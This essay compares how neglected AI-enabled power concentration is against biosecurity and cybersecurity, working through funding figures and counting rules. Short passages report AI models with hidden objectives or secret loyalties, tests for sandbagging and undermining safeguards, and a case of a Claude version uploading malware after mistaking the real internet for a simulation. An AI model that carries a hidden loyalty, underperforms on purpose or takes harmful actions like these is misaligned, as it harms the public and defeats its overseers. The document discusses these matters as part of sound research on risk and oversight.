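The $4 million programme Hadshar mentions was apparently run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute reviewed applications in two rounds, in July and October 2024. According to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, it planned to give between $1 million and $4 million in total and funded 13 projects. The $4 million was therefore a ceiling, and projects could last up to three years. Spread evenly over three years, $4 million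 would be about $1.3 million a year, which scores 9.8 for neglectedness instead of 8.8.

Some of the grants were for work well outside the extreme case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was funded to investigate how AI developers gain political influence, and OpenMined to build a system that pays publishers when AI uses their content. Other grants came closer, such as those for a risk index of how AI contributes to authoritarian rule and a model for forecasting when power might become permanently locked in. A strict count of money for extreme power concentration would therefore be lower than $4 million. Many of the recipients are also not among the organisations Hadshar lists as active or interested in the problem. Either she missed some relevant people in her headcount, or she did not think their work was aimed at the extreme case.

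The Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that only strengthened existing checks on concentrated power without addressing what AI changes. It wanted its funding to add something that established institutions were not already doing, which is consistent with counting only AI-specific work.

A larger source of money appeared in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, published its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, inviting applications until 2 July 2026 in twelve areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and government use of AI. Longview expected typical grants to start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year, but announced no total. One typical grant in each area would cost between $1.2 million and $24 million a year in all. Adding the upper figure to the earlier $4 million would lower the neglectedness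 score from 8.8 to about 7.1. Because a few grants can considerably change the score of such a small field, Hadshar's figures from 2025 may already be out of date.

Staffing seems to have grown more slowly, though the evidence is thin. One researcher in the area guessed in 2026 that perhaps a dozen people worked on the problem full time, which is consistent with Hadshar's earlier description. A Coefficient Giving staff member has invited people with plans for such work to apply for career-change funding, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the risk in 2027. This was a personal comment, but the funder probably does not have a general policy of leaving the subject to political scientists.

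Longview Philanthropy calls extreme power concentration one of the most neglected problems of our time, yet also says that most of its twelve areas "already have active research communities". It reconciles these claims by arguing that the communities have not taken the radical implications of continued AI progress seriously enough. Biosecurity funders made much the same argument about extreme pandemics, and Longview, like them, offers no measurement to support it.

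Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Longview accepts defences that are not specific to AI, because many checks and balances apply generally. It also treats the existing scholars as potential recruits. Its career funding is open to academics in political science, law and economics, and can pay for a professor to teach less and study how AI might concentrate power.

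## The same counting rule applied to all three fields

Published figures for the three fields range from a $4 million grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration to $247.5 billion of spending on cybersecurity. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each author chose to include. The table below groups the figures by counting rule so readers can compare the fields under the same rule.

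Some rows are based on headcounts, converted to dollars at an assumed $200,000 a year per full-time worker. At that rate, the 40 to 60 full-time workers in Chaver's survey of AI security cost $8–12 million a year. 80,000 Hours knows of only "a few dozen people" working on AI-enabled power concentration, fewer of them full time. If that means between 12 and 36 full-time workers, they cost $2.4–7.2 million a year.

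| Field | Rule | Dollars a year | Date and coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Field-wide | $5.6 billion | 2012, US civilian programmes | Old, and only one country |
| | Field-wide | $27 billion | 2026, US biodefence | Broader definition; agencies may spend less |
| | Field-wide | about $130 billion | Early 2024, worldwide, public and private | Quick estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five |
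| | Weighted | about $1 billion | 2020, adjusted for usefulness against the worst pandemics | One specialist's guess |
| | AI-specific | $1–10 million | Early 2024, philanthropy only | Omits governments and AI developers |
| Cybersecurity | Field-wide | $247.5 billion | Forecast for 2026, customers worldwide | Mostly buys protection against ordinary attackers |
| | AI-specific, shortlist | $8–12 million | Winter of 2025–26, the six areas on Chaver's shortlist | Misses private work at AI companies; assumed cost per person |
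| | AI-specific, all areas | $52–99 million | Winter of 2025–26, all twelve areas Chaver counted | As above, with assumed working hours and possible double counting |
| Political power | Partial | $10–100 million | 2024, institutes that protect democracy | Omits most professors and all governments |
| | Field-wide, scholars | $2 billion | Undated, 20,000 political scientists at $100,000 each | Illustration, not an estimate |
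| | Field-wide, armies | $1.2 trillion | 2023, NATO military budgets | Most of the money has other purposes |
| | AI-specific | $2.4–7.2 million | 2025–26, specialists in AI-enabled power concentration | Vague headcount; assumed cost per person |

The worldwide biosecurity figure and the AI-specific one both come from *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, the 2024 count that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Only biosecurity has a published weighted figure.

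Spending totals depend on the definition used, even within one country and one year. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019, while another count put planned spending for that year at about $3 billion. The latest figures are also unstable. Leader's Edge (2025), a trade magazine, reported that the main federal agencies in the field had more than $20 billion in 2024, but that the Trump administration began cutting or eliminating many of their programmes early in 2025.

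### Scores under each rule

80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale amounts to the formula 22 − 2 log₁₀ R, where R is annual spending on the problem in dollars. At a relevance weight of 1%, the worldwide field contributes $1.3 billion to biosecurity's total, and AI-specific work adds a few million. The logarithm of that total is about 9.1, so biosecurity scores 3.8.

The middle column below uses a weight of 1% for every field. The only weight anyone has used in practice is similar. Lewis's guess of $1 billion for the worst pandemics is 0.8% of $130 billion, although he made it four years before that total existed.

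| Field | Field-wide | Weighted at 1% | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, worldwide | −0.2 | 3.8 | 8 to 10 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.8 | 3.2 | 7.8 to 8.2 (shortlist), 6.0 to 6.6 (all areas) |
| Political power, counting institutes and scholars | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.3 to 9.2 |
| Political power, also counting armies | −2.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 to 9.2 |

All three fields look neglected when only AI-specific work is counted, and none does when all work in the field is counted. The AI-specific scores are also close: 80,000 Hours considers a three-point difference a close call, and if the problems are otherwise equal, only the extremes of the score ranges differ by more than that. Someone who counts only AI-specific work therefore can't use neglectedness to rank political power below the other two.

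The field-wide result for political power is the least certain. The institutes alone would score 6 to 8, which looks fairly neglected, but their budgets cover only a small part of the field. A complete count would also include courts, election officials and legislatures, and nobody has added up what they spend on keeping power in check.

Comparing these numbers can easily be misleading. The US government's $6 billion for biosecurity in 2012 is 60 to 600 times the $10–100 million that 80,000 Hours estimates for work related to totalitarianism, which makes politics look far more neglected. But if NATO's military budgets count as work against totalitarianism, politics receives 200 times as much as biosecurity.

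Both comparisons are lopsided. The $6 billion covers only one country, and using the worldwide $130 billion instead reduces the ratio of military spending to cover from 200 to about nine. More importantly, armies are general-purpose institutions that deter dictators among many other things. The equivalent for biosecurity is the whole health system, which treats the victims of any pandemic. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* puts worldwide spending on public health at $10 trillion a year, about eight times NATO's budgets. If general-purpose institutions count in both fields, biosecurity is again the more crowded one. To defend counting armies but not hospitals, someone would have to show that armies do more against a lasting dictatorship than hospitals do against an engineered pandemic.

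### Where the order changes

Even with a small relevance weight, broader spending can exceed all the AI-specific money. Counting 1% of the $6 billion for biosecurity adds $60 million to that field, and counting 0.01% of the $1.2 trillion in military spending adds $120 million to politics. With those weights, politics is the more crowded field. If the military weight falls to 0.001%, military spending adds only $12 million and biosecurity is more crowded.

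Biosecurity and political power change order at the point where their weighted amounts are equal. The next table holds the biosecurity weight at 1% and shows how much of the existing political effort would have to be relevant to reach that point. It ignores AI-specific spending, which is small in both fields.

| Existing political effort | Break-even weight against US biosecurity in 2012 ($6 billion) | Break-even weight against worldwide biosecurity ($130 billion) |
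|---|---|---|
| Institutes, at the upper estimate of $100 million | 60% | None, even at 100% |
| Scholars, at $2 billion | 3% | 65% |
| NATO armies, at $1.2 trillion | 0.005% | 0.11% |

Doubling the biosecurity weight doubles every entry in the table. A sceptic who thinks that 1% of worldwide biosecurity work helps against AI-enabled pandemics would have to think that 65% of the illustrative $2 billion of political science helps against AI-enabled power concentration before calling politics more crowded. That is possible, because research on how elected leaders remove limits on their power may apply very well to the AI case. If the two weights are equal, it would take 650,000 political scientists at $200,000 each to match the $130 billion of biosecurity work.

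Army budgets are so large that counting about a thousandth of them towards politics would make it as crowded as biosecurity. For ranking the fields on neglectedness alone, it is therefore more useful to estimate what armies contribute than to count political scientists.

By the same method, an AI-specific count is a fair approximation only if a very small share of the older work is relevant. About $5 million of AI-specific biosecurity work equals one part in 26,000 of the worldwide field, and the $10 million for Chaver's shortlist equals one part in 25,000 of cybersecurity spending. If that share of the older work is relevant, the true R is double the AI-specific figure. Doubling R lowers the score by only 0.6 points, but counting 1% of the older work lowers the biosecurity score by four to six points. For political power, about one part in 400 of the scholars' older work equals the AI-specific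 work, so the approximation is safer there as long as armies don't count.

### Why nobody has measured the weights

Some published spending shares look like relevance weights. Coefficient Giving's figures imply that 8.6% of American civilian biosecurity spending in 2012 went to programmes that dealt only with biodefence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports an analysis by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which found that only 2% of federal biodefence money went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. Applying these shares to the $5.6 billion spent in 2012 gives $478 million and about $110 million.

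But both describe a programme's purpose rather than how much it helps. A laboratory network set up to track ordinary flu is not a biodefence-only programme and does nothing to stop a terrorist from acquiring a weapon, yet it could be the first to notice an engineered virus. A programme devoted entirely to anthrax would count in full towards the 8.6% but do little against a pandemic.

Lewis pictured each existing biosecurity project as an arrow. Its length is the project's funding, and its direction shows how closely the project's aims match the prevention of global catastrophes. A relevance weight would come from adding up how far the arrows reach in the direction of catastrophe prevention. Budget documents list the funding, but somebody has to judge the direction of each project.

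Those judgments also depend on the threat. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* gives the example of testing sewage for pathogens. Testing is much more likely to work against an engineered virus that spreads without symptoms, in a country that treats most of its wastewater, than against a deadly animal disease in a country that treats little. The programme's weight therefore varies by scenario, and averaging the weights requires a probability for each scenario. The compiler looked for good models of how likely the different threats are but found none, and called drawing a boundary around the relevant part of biosecurity "a doomed project".

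Political power has the same difficulty. Research on military coups may matter a great deal if a plotter still needs soldiers, but very little if the army is automated. Political power has also been studied less, and 80,000 Hours assigned almost no relevance to democracy institutes without looking closely at their work.

A rougher approach would be to list measures that specialists think would help in the worst case and check how many existing budgets already pay for. In biosecurity, researchers at the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity estimated that a global stockpile of reusable respirators for essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of the American biodefence budget, yet 80,000 Hours says many countries still have inadequate stocks of protective equipment. This suggests that much of the field's money goes elsewhere,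 although one missing measure isn't enough to establish a weight. The same test would work for political power, for instance by checking whether any existing body inspects military AI for hidden loyalties.

### What happens when the rules are mixed

Taking numbers from different columns can produce the alleged asymmetry even if the fields do not differ. Suppose someone uses the AI-specific count for biosecurity and for Chaver's security shortlist, but counts every scholar of democracy and dictatorship for political power. Biosecurity then scores 8 to 10, the shortlist about 8, and political power 3.4. The gap is at least 4.4 points, too large to call the scores close. Counting armies as well would widen it to at least ten points.

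Using different counting rules for different fields can disadvantage any of them just as easily. If biosecurity gets the field-wide count and political power gets the AI-specific count, biosecurity scores 8.5 to 9.4 points lower than political power.

80,000 Hours' current profiles come closer to this second mixture. Under neglectedness, its pandemics profile cites the $27 billion and the $130 billion, and describes the resources for preventing pandemics as "only modest". Its profile of extreme power concentration bases its neglectedness judgment on a count of a few dozen people. Converting these figures into scores would make power concentration look vastly more neglected, though 80,000 Hours doesn't draw that conclusion. The pandemics profile also says that work on the most catastrophic outbreaks, a narrower category than the dollar figures cover, is especially neglected. Still, the mixture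 in these two profiles favours political power, while the organisation's older remark about political scientists counted against work on democracy.

The pandemics profile says that biosecurity's existing infrastructure may make the work more tractable but "also makes it arguably less neglected". An author who counts biosecurity's infrastructure as an advantage but treats political science only as competition is also applying different rules to the two fields, even if the dollar counts match.

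The AI-specific column also has mismatches, though they probably matter less than the choice of column. The biosecurity figure includes only philanthropy, whereas the cybersecurity figure includes staff at companies. The illustration for scholars assumes half the cost per person used for the AI specialists, and using the same cost would lower the scholars' score by 0.6 points.

### Do narrow categories always look neglected?

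Someone could object that the AI-specific column proves nothing, because any problem looks neglected if its category is narrow enough. Splitting a field into 100 equal parts does raise each part's neglectedness score by four points, even though the total amount of work stays the same.

Chaver's survey supports neglectedness scores from about 6 to 12, depending on which areas are counted together. All twelve areas together score 6.0 to 6.6, and the six on her shortlist score about 8. The smallest area, work on AI that runs without oversight, has one to five contributors. It scores between 10.6 and 12.3 if each of them spends a third to half of a full-time job on it.

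The scale of the problem has to shrink with the category. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is k/R, where k combines scale and solvability and R is the relevant resources. Splitting a problem into 100 equal and independent parts divides both k and R by 100 for each part, so the value of an extra dollar stays the same. Narrowing a category makes it a better choice only if the chosen part has a larger share of the importance than of the resources.

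Suppose that AI-enabled attacks account for 10% of the danger in biosecurity and receive $5 million of the $130 billion spent worldwide. If no other work helped, an extra dollar for the AI-specific part would do 2,600 times as much good as a dollar spread across the whole field. If 1% of the other work helps, the advantage drops to about ten times, and if 10% helps, it disappears. As long as AI-specific spending is tiny, the advantage is roughly that part's share of the danger divided by the relevance weight. A narrow category is therefore legitimate when most of the outside work doesn't reduce the risk inside it, and anyone who uses one has to justify the weight they choose.

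A project's label is a poor substitute for that argument. The 2024 count's compiler guessed that effective altruists provide more than 80% of philanthropic money specifically for global catastrophic biological risks. Few others use the term, so a search for it mostly finds effective altruists. The compiler could not establish who pays for the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens orders for dangerous DNA, but thought it slightly more likely than not that the member companies pay for it themselves. Their screening would work against an attacker who used AI, but a count of philanthropic projects labelled "AI and biology" leaves it out. "AI-enabled power concentration" is also a specialist phrase, and a lawyer who works to limit a president's control of the armed forces would probably not use it.

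Categories also have to be equally narrow in every field. Chaver's shortlist is too narrow for this comparison. She chose its areas partly because few people work in them, so its high neglectedness score results from how she selected the areas. The shortlist also mostly covers protecting AI systems and leaves out most defence against AI-assisted attacks. Using all twelve of her areas is fairer, and makes cybersecurity the least neglected of the three fields on an AI-specific count, 1.7 to 3.2 points below political power.

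## Reasons other than neglectedness for treating the fields differently

If everyone counts only AI-specific work, neglectedness is not a reason to rank political power below biosecurity and cybersecurity. A funder may still have another reason to rank it lower, but that reason has to be true and must not be one that would also have kept funders out of biosecurity or cybersecurity. Most of the proposed reasons are about how easy it is to make progress, how likely the harm is, or what damage the work itself might do, though people sometimes present them as part of a claim that the field is crowded.

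### How well each field covers its worst cases

Biosecurity funders argued that a large field paid little attention to the most extreme pandemics. Political science would be different if its scholars already studied comparably extreme political outcomes, because more of their work would then help against AI-enabled power concentration. That difference would be an argument about neglectedness.

This is partly true. Scholars have studied coups and the collapse of democracies closely, with many complete examples to learn from. 80,000 Hours cites Haggard and Kaufman's overview of how democracies decline and De Bruin's account of the 1981 coup in Ghana, which only ten soldiers carried out. Biosecurity researchers have no modern example of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and Covid-19 did not get governments to focus on such events. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told Ruhl in 2023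 that policymakers were "suffering from pandemic fatigue". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, saw little government interest in anything bigger than Covid-19.

However, extreme power concentration would be worse than a coup in one country. 80,000 Hours says there may be a long path to it from seizing one institution. Historians can describe how the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and how factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. But those machines automated particular kinds of work, while AI might automate many kinds at once. 80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme power concentration and considers interference with what people know and believe the least well studied.

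Existing scholarship covers the takeover of a single country much better than lasting control of the whole world. Cybersecurity has a similar gap in protection against the most capable states.

Even if political science covers its worst cases better, this changes neglectedness only modestly. Suppose all of the illustrative $2 billion a year of political scholarship is relevant to the AI risk, but only 1% of the $130 billion spent on biosecurity is. Excluding armies from both, political power scores 3.4 on neglectedness and biosecurity 3.8, a difference 80,000 Hours would consider a close call. This difference only partly separates the fields and is too small to justify leaving one of them out.

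### What AI developers can test and control

AI companies can act directly against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes testing models on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. The tests cover whether a model gives useful information, such as how to fix problems in the laboratory, and whether it can use tools to order materials. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. If a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. The company can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or give access only to people it trusts.

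Cybersecurity works in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Requests that could lead to a seizure of power are harder to filter than dangerous requests about biology or hacking. Someone planning a coup might ask for a speech, a duty roster and a summary of emergency law, none of which looks dangerous. Biology and hacking also have many legitimate uses, but developers can more easily list the worrying steps in those fields.

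A bigger difference is whom the company has to guard against. The usual biological attacker is an outsider, but in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, the plotter may be the company's chief executive or a head of state whose government is a customer. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the advice of its internal safety group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This works well if the leaders want the safeguards to succeed, but much less well if one of them is the threat. However, OpenAI says that safeguards for Critical models must withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it.

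The measures researchers proposed in 2025 narrow this gap. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, looking for weaknesses in the rules that developers train their models to follow, and training AI to obey the law. Researchers have already built models with hidden objectives, though these are basic and easy to detect. An auditor with enough access could test a model in many situations, examine its internal workings, and look for suspicious training data. Law-following AI should refuse to help a president who illegally shuts down a legislature, but it might not refuse if the president had changed the law first.

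Rules for models also fail, in every field. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, conceded at a Harvard event that the company's model, Claude, does not always follow its constitution, the document describing how it should behave. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a case in which the Mythos 5 version uploaded malware to a public software library after mistaking the real internet for a simulation. It also describes a case in which Yemeni soldiers used Claude to help design missile-guidance software. Someone who thinks such rules are too unreliable to protect democracy should equally doubt their reliability against hackers.

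Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. A coup would probably depend on specialised military or government systems, so rules for general-access models may miss the most important political power cases.

The tools against biological and cyber misuse are thus better developed, which partly distinguishes these fields from political power. But this is a difference in tractability, and it can't explain why funders chose biosecurity in 2015, years before OpenAI's framework existed. 80,000 Hours' uncertainty about how to improve on existing democracy work also concerns tractability, though it appeared alongside a remark about crowding.

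### OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks

The Preparedness Framework is a documented way of choosing among risks without considering how many people already work on them. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria, and the company judged that biological and cyber misuse meet all five. The last column below applies the same criteria to the takeovers that Davidson and colleagues describe.

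| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological and cyber misuse | Seizing power with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes, for example through secretly loyal military systems |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Yes | Only in part |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Yes | Yes if the takeover or the new regime is violent, otherwise uncertain |
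| Net new | Nobody could achieve the same result at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021 | Yes | Yes for a coup that needs few human helpers, no for familiar tactics |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Yes | Yes for a sudden or permanent takeover, doubtful for a slow one |

The main obstacle is the difficulty of measuring how much easier a model would make a coup. A company can test whether its model will help to plan one, but that measures only the model's willingness to help. Hacking is easier to test. OpenAI warns under its cyber category that a model able to break into all software could let one actor hack military systems. Hacking military systems is also one route to a coup, so OpenAI's cyber safeguards already give some protection against a takeover by an outsider.

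OpenAI has a second list for dangers that it can't yet measure well or that could undermine its other safeguards. It moved nuclear weapons there in 2025, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. None of the list's five entries is about people concentrating power. Political power would fit the list's description, though, since OpenAI uses it for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more study. Two entries, on models that underperform in tests and models that undermine safeguards, already cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and a hidden loyalty is a tendency of the same kind.

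In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion, the category closest to politics, from both lists. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for models, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

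OpenAI said that the risks did not fit its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The second reason resembles the argument that politics is other people's job, and it would also exclude biology. OpenAI's guidelines for the most dangerous biological models include contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called for a society-wide defence against new pathogens, using measures that don't depend on the particular pathogen.

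OpenAI's decision therefore has to rest on the first reason. Its measure of severe harm counts deaths, grave injuries and money, so a bloodless loss of self-government might not qualify as severe. OpenAI can apply this clear rule consistently, but people who value political freedom for its own sake have good reason to object to it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI prepared only for specific, named and measurable dangers. He also wrote that the need for a response from society did not excuse the company from tracking persuasion itself. His criticism of preparing only for measurable dangers is stronger when applied to funders, because they can pay researchers to develop new tests, while a company deciding whether to release a model next month needs tests that already exist.

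These criteria partly separate biological and cyber misuse from political power, mostly because they favour what OpenAI can measure. They may not last, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Developers' rules about political power

OpenAI does have rules about political power outside that framework. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ban using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". They also ban using the models to create biological and cyber weapons, and they apply wherever OpenAI deploys its models. OpenAI issued a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but the red lines did not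 change, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

The red lines don't mention coups, though they cover much of what a plotter might want from a model. OpenAI has addressed concentration of power more directly elsewhere. In April 2026, Altman promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". On 14 September, he warned that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control to AI or if power became concentrated in one person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

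So at least one leading developer, OpenAI, treats concentrated power as a danger and has given its models some relevant rules. For biological and cyber risks, its Preparedness Framework also includes tests, thresholds and safeguards that OpenAI must have in place before it releases a model, but the framework has no such threshold for seizing power. Users can't override the highest level of the *Model Spec*, but OpenAI can revise it, so it gives little protection if the danger comes from the company's own leaders. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

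### Opponents, partisanship and charity law

Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, and hardly anyone wants a handful of people to rule everyone else. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing such rule is in the interest of almost everybody, including most people who are powerful today, because they could lose out to a rival. Political work does have organised opponents, but the controversy is over particular measures, so it should be compared with controversy over particular biosecurity measures rather than with the popularity of preventing pandemics.

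Comparing individual measures across the fields gives a more mixed picture. A single member can block decisions under the Biological Weapons Convention, and pandemic fatigue makes policymakers reluctant to pay for preparedness. States have run biological weapons programmes, and cybersecurity exists because human opponents keep attacking. If funders ruled out every field that faces organised opposition, they would have had to avoid security altogether.

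The fields still differ in what opponents control. Unlike most hackers, a president who wants to escape legal limits already commands much of the government that enforces them. Executives with exclusive access to advanced AI could likewise refuse an audit or hide what they were doing. This kind of resistance makes political work less tractable, particularly once someone has started to accumulate power, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the reasons the problem may be too hard.

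Work on politics can also look partisan. A funder that criticises one party's leader may lose the trust of officials it needs for its biosecurity work, and US law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. These are good reasons to stay away from elections, but much weaker reasons to avoid studying who should command military AI or auditing models, since an auditor would look for hidden loyalty to any politician or company.

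Biosecurity funders showed how to do political work without choosing a party. The panel that received Open Philanthropy's first biosecurity grant was led by Lieberman, a former Democratic vice-presidential candidate, and Ridge, a former Republican governor. Longview Philanthropy's interest in government use of AI suggests that at least one funder thinks it can support some work on political power too.

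Partisanship is therefore a reason to treat electoral work differently from most other projects, but not to treat AI-enabled power concentration as a whole differently from biosecurity. Koehler doubts both the tractability and the neglectedness of politics, and this objection supports only the doubt about tractability.

### Information hazards and backfire

Warnings about how to seize power might reach people who want to seize it. 80,000 Hours considers this a serious danger and lists three ways the work could backfire. It could provoke those who stand to gain from concentrated power into opposing safeguards, give plotters ideas, or start a scramble in which people move first because they believe their rivals are about to take control.

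80,000 Hours calls work to prevent power grabs "a bit of a minefield". Some measures against one group could help another seize power. For example, stronger government oversight would make it harder for a company to take over, but might give officials the means to do so themselves.

The same objection applies to biosecurity. An account of how to make a virus more dangerous could help an attacker, and pathogens can leak from the laboratories that study them. Funders responded by changing what they supported and published. Ruhl included a checklist to help grantmakers notice information hazards and security dilemmas, in which one side's defensive preparations look threatening to another. Philanthropists can also discuss the broad measures he favoured without describing any dangerous virus in detail.

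Political work calls for similar precautions. 80,000 Hours suggests putting more effort into transparency and audits than into detailed descriptions of how a takeover could succeed. It recommends calmer language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and advises people to choose another problem if they don't have good judgment on these matters or someone to give them feedback. These precautions can hinder defensive work, because an auditor has to know how someone might plant a secret loyalty, just as a vaccine researcher has to know something about the virus.

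A published recipe for a pathogen could give a small group a destructive ability it lacked before, whereas coup plotters can already read books on the subject, and Davidson and colleagues have published their scenarios. The people best placed to misuse advanced AI are also likely to be well informed, so they may need little help thinking of it. But talk of a takeover can be dangerous even without technical secrets, because it may change what rivals expect of each other. Fear of another country's biological weapons programme can have a similar effect.

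The risk that work will backfire is a reason to choose projects and people carefully, but it doesn't justify excluding political power, because funders faced the same problem in biosecurity and went ahead with precautions. The risk is also separate from neglectedness, since it doesn't depend on how many political scientists there are.

### Concentrating or spreading dangerous capabilities

Wider access to advanced AI makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it also gives more people the means to build weapons. Some participants in online discussions of AI risk therefore expect most measures against concentrated power to do more harm than good. They argue that advanced AI may make very destructive weapons cheap. Deterrence would then be unreliable, because too many people would have such weapons. Defenders would have to stop every kind of weapon that AI could design, and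 controlling the materials might mean watching every laboratory. If none of that is feasible, a government would have to restrict the most capable AI and hold enough power to enforce the restriction.

80,000 Hours accepts part of this. A single AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and total control by one country would end the risk of war between great powers. If only one actor had dangerous AI, terrorists could not use it to make pathogens. But 80,000 Hours thinks regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce these dangers without a dictatorship. It also warns that a race to become the only power could make everyone take greater risks. It concludes that the net effect on other AI risks is unclear.

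The objection is strong against only some of the proposed measures:

| Measure | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on dangerous misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Reduces it | Little or none |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reduces it | Little or none |
| Sharing the best AI with legislators and auditors | Reduces it | Small, if they keep it secure |
| Building data centres in more democracies | Reduces it | Uncertain, depends on who controls them |
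| Releasing the most capable AI to everyone | Probably reduces it | Increases it unless safeguards work |

The first three measures spread the ability to check on AI, or control over it, without giving everybody access to dangerous capabilities. A legislature could limit a small number of powerful AI systems, just as it controls an army without arming every citizen. People who believe governments must restrict advanced AI have even more reason to support such checks, because the restriction would leave a few people in charge of the technology.

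Biosecurity and cybersecurity measures have the opposite side effect of concentrating power. A company that reserves its best hacking tools for trusted partners makes attacks less likely but also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Better protection against theft slows the spread of AI, which concentrates power somewhat, although 80,000 Hours expects such protection to reduce concentration overall by making it harder for insiders to plant secret loyalties. Chaver acknowledged a similar objection to her shortlist, and Coefficient Giving adopted a revised version of the shortlist anyway. Ruling out fields that worsen another risk would rule out all three.

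OpenAI tries to account for both dangers in its public statements. Altman wants as many people as possible to have advanced AI, but can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some of this "empowerment" for more resilience. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Because OpenAI sells AI, it benefits from wide distribution, so its support is weak evidence that wide distribution is safe, but the conflict it describes between empowerment and resilience is real.

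The trade-off between restricting access and widening it is a good reason to compare projects by their effects on several risks. It does not show that the fields should be treated differently, since both options have drawbacks.

### How likely the harm is

A funder could accept all of this and still consider AI-enabled power concentration less likely than a biological or cyber catastrophe. That would be a legitimate reason, based on importance, if the estimates supported it, but they don't yet. 80,000 Hours' figure of about 0.3% for stable totalitarianism excludes shorter or less complete takeovers. Its profile of extreme power concentration describes some of the mechanisms as "decently likely" but gives no overall probability.

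It does cite forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Such weapons would be a step towards an automated coup, but most countries that own them will presumably never have such a coup.

Timing is a stronger reason to treat the fields differently. A hacker needs a model that can break into computers, and OpenAI believes it already has one. A leader who wants to rule without soldiers or officials needs AI that can do most of their work. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of automating every occupation by 2116. A funder who expects progress to be that slow has a sound reason to work on cyberattacks first.

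This reason is less convincing if AI progress is fast, or if an early takeover needs AI to replace only a small part of an army. A funder that already supports work against AI takeover also can't rely on it, because AI takeover requires AI at least as capable as the systems a human plotter would need. A low estimate of AI progress would therefore count against both kinds of work.

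## How to tell a principled criterion from a selective one

A funder is using neglectedness selectively if it counts every political scientist but only the few people working on AI and biology, and has no reason for the difference. Its staff may have done this because they disliked political work from the start and wanted a respectable reason to avoid it. They may also have copied a colleague's estimate, assessed the two fields years apart, or honestly believed that more of the political research was relevant and never written that down. A critic who alleges selective use only has to show that the reason is missing, but an accusation of bias also requires evidence of what influenced the decision.

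### Experiments on criteria that shift

Psychologists have studied shifting criteria in hiring, where they can change one fact about an applicant and keep everything else the same. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a man and others about an identically described woman. Participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever strengths the man had, but they did not think he was tougher or a better communicator than the woman. Those who shifted their criteria also tended to consider themselves more objective.

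In another experiment, participants committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the bias against women disappeared.

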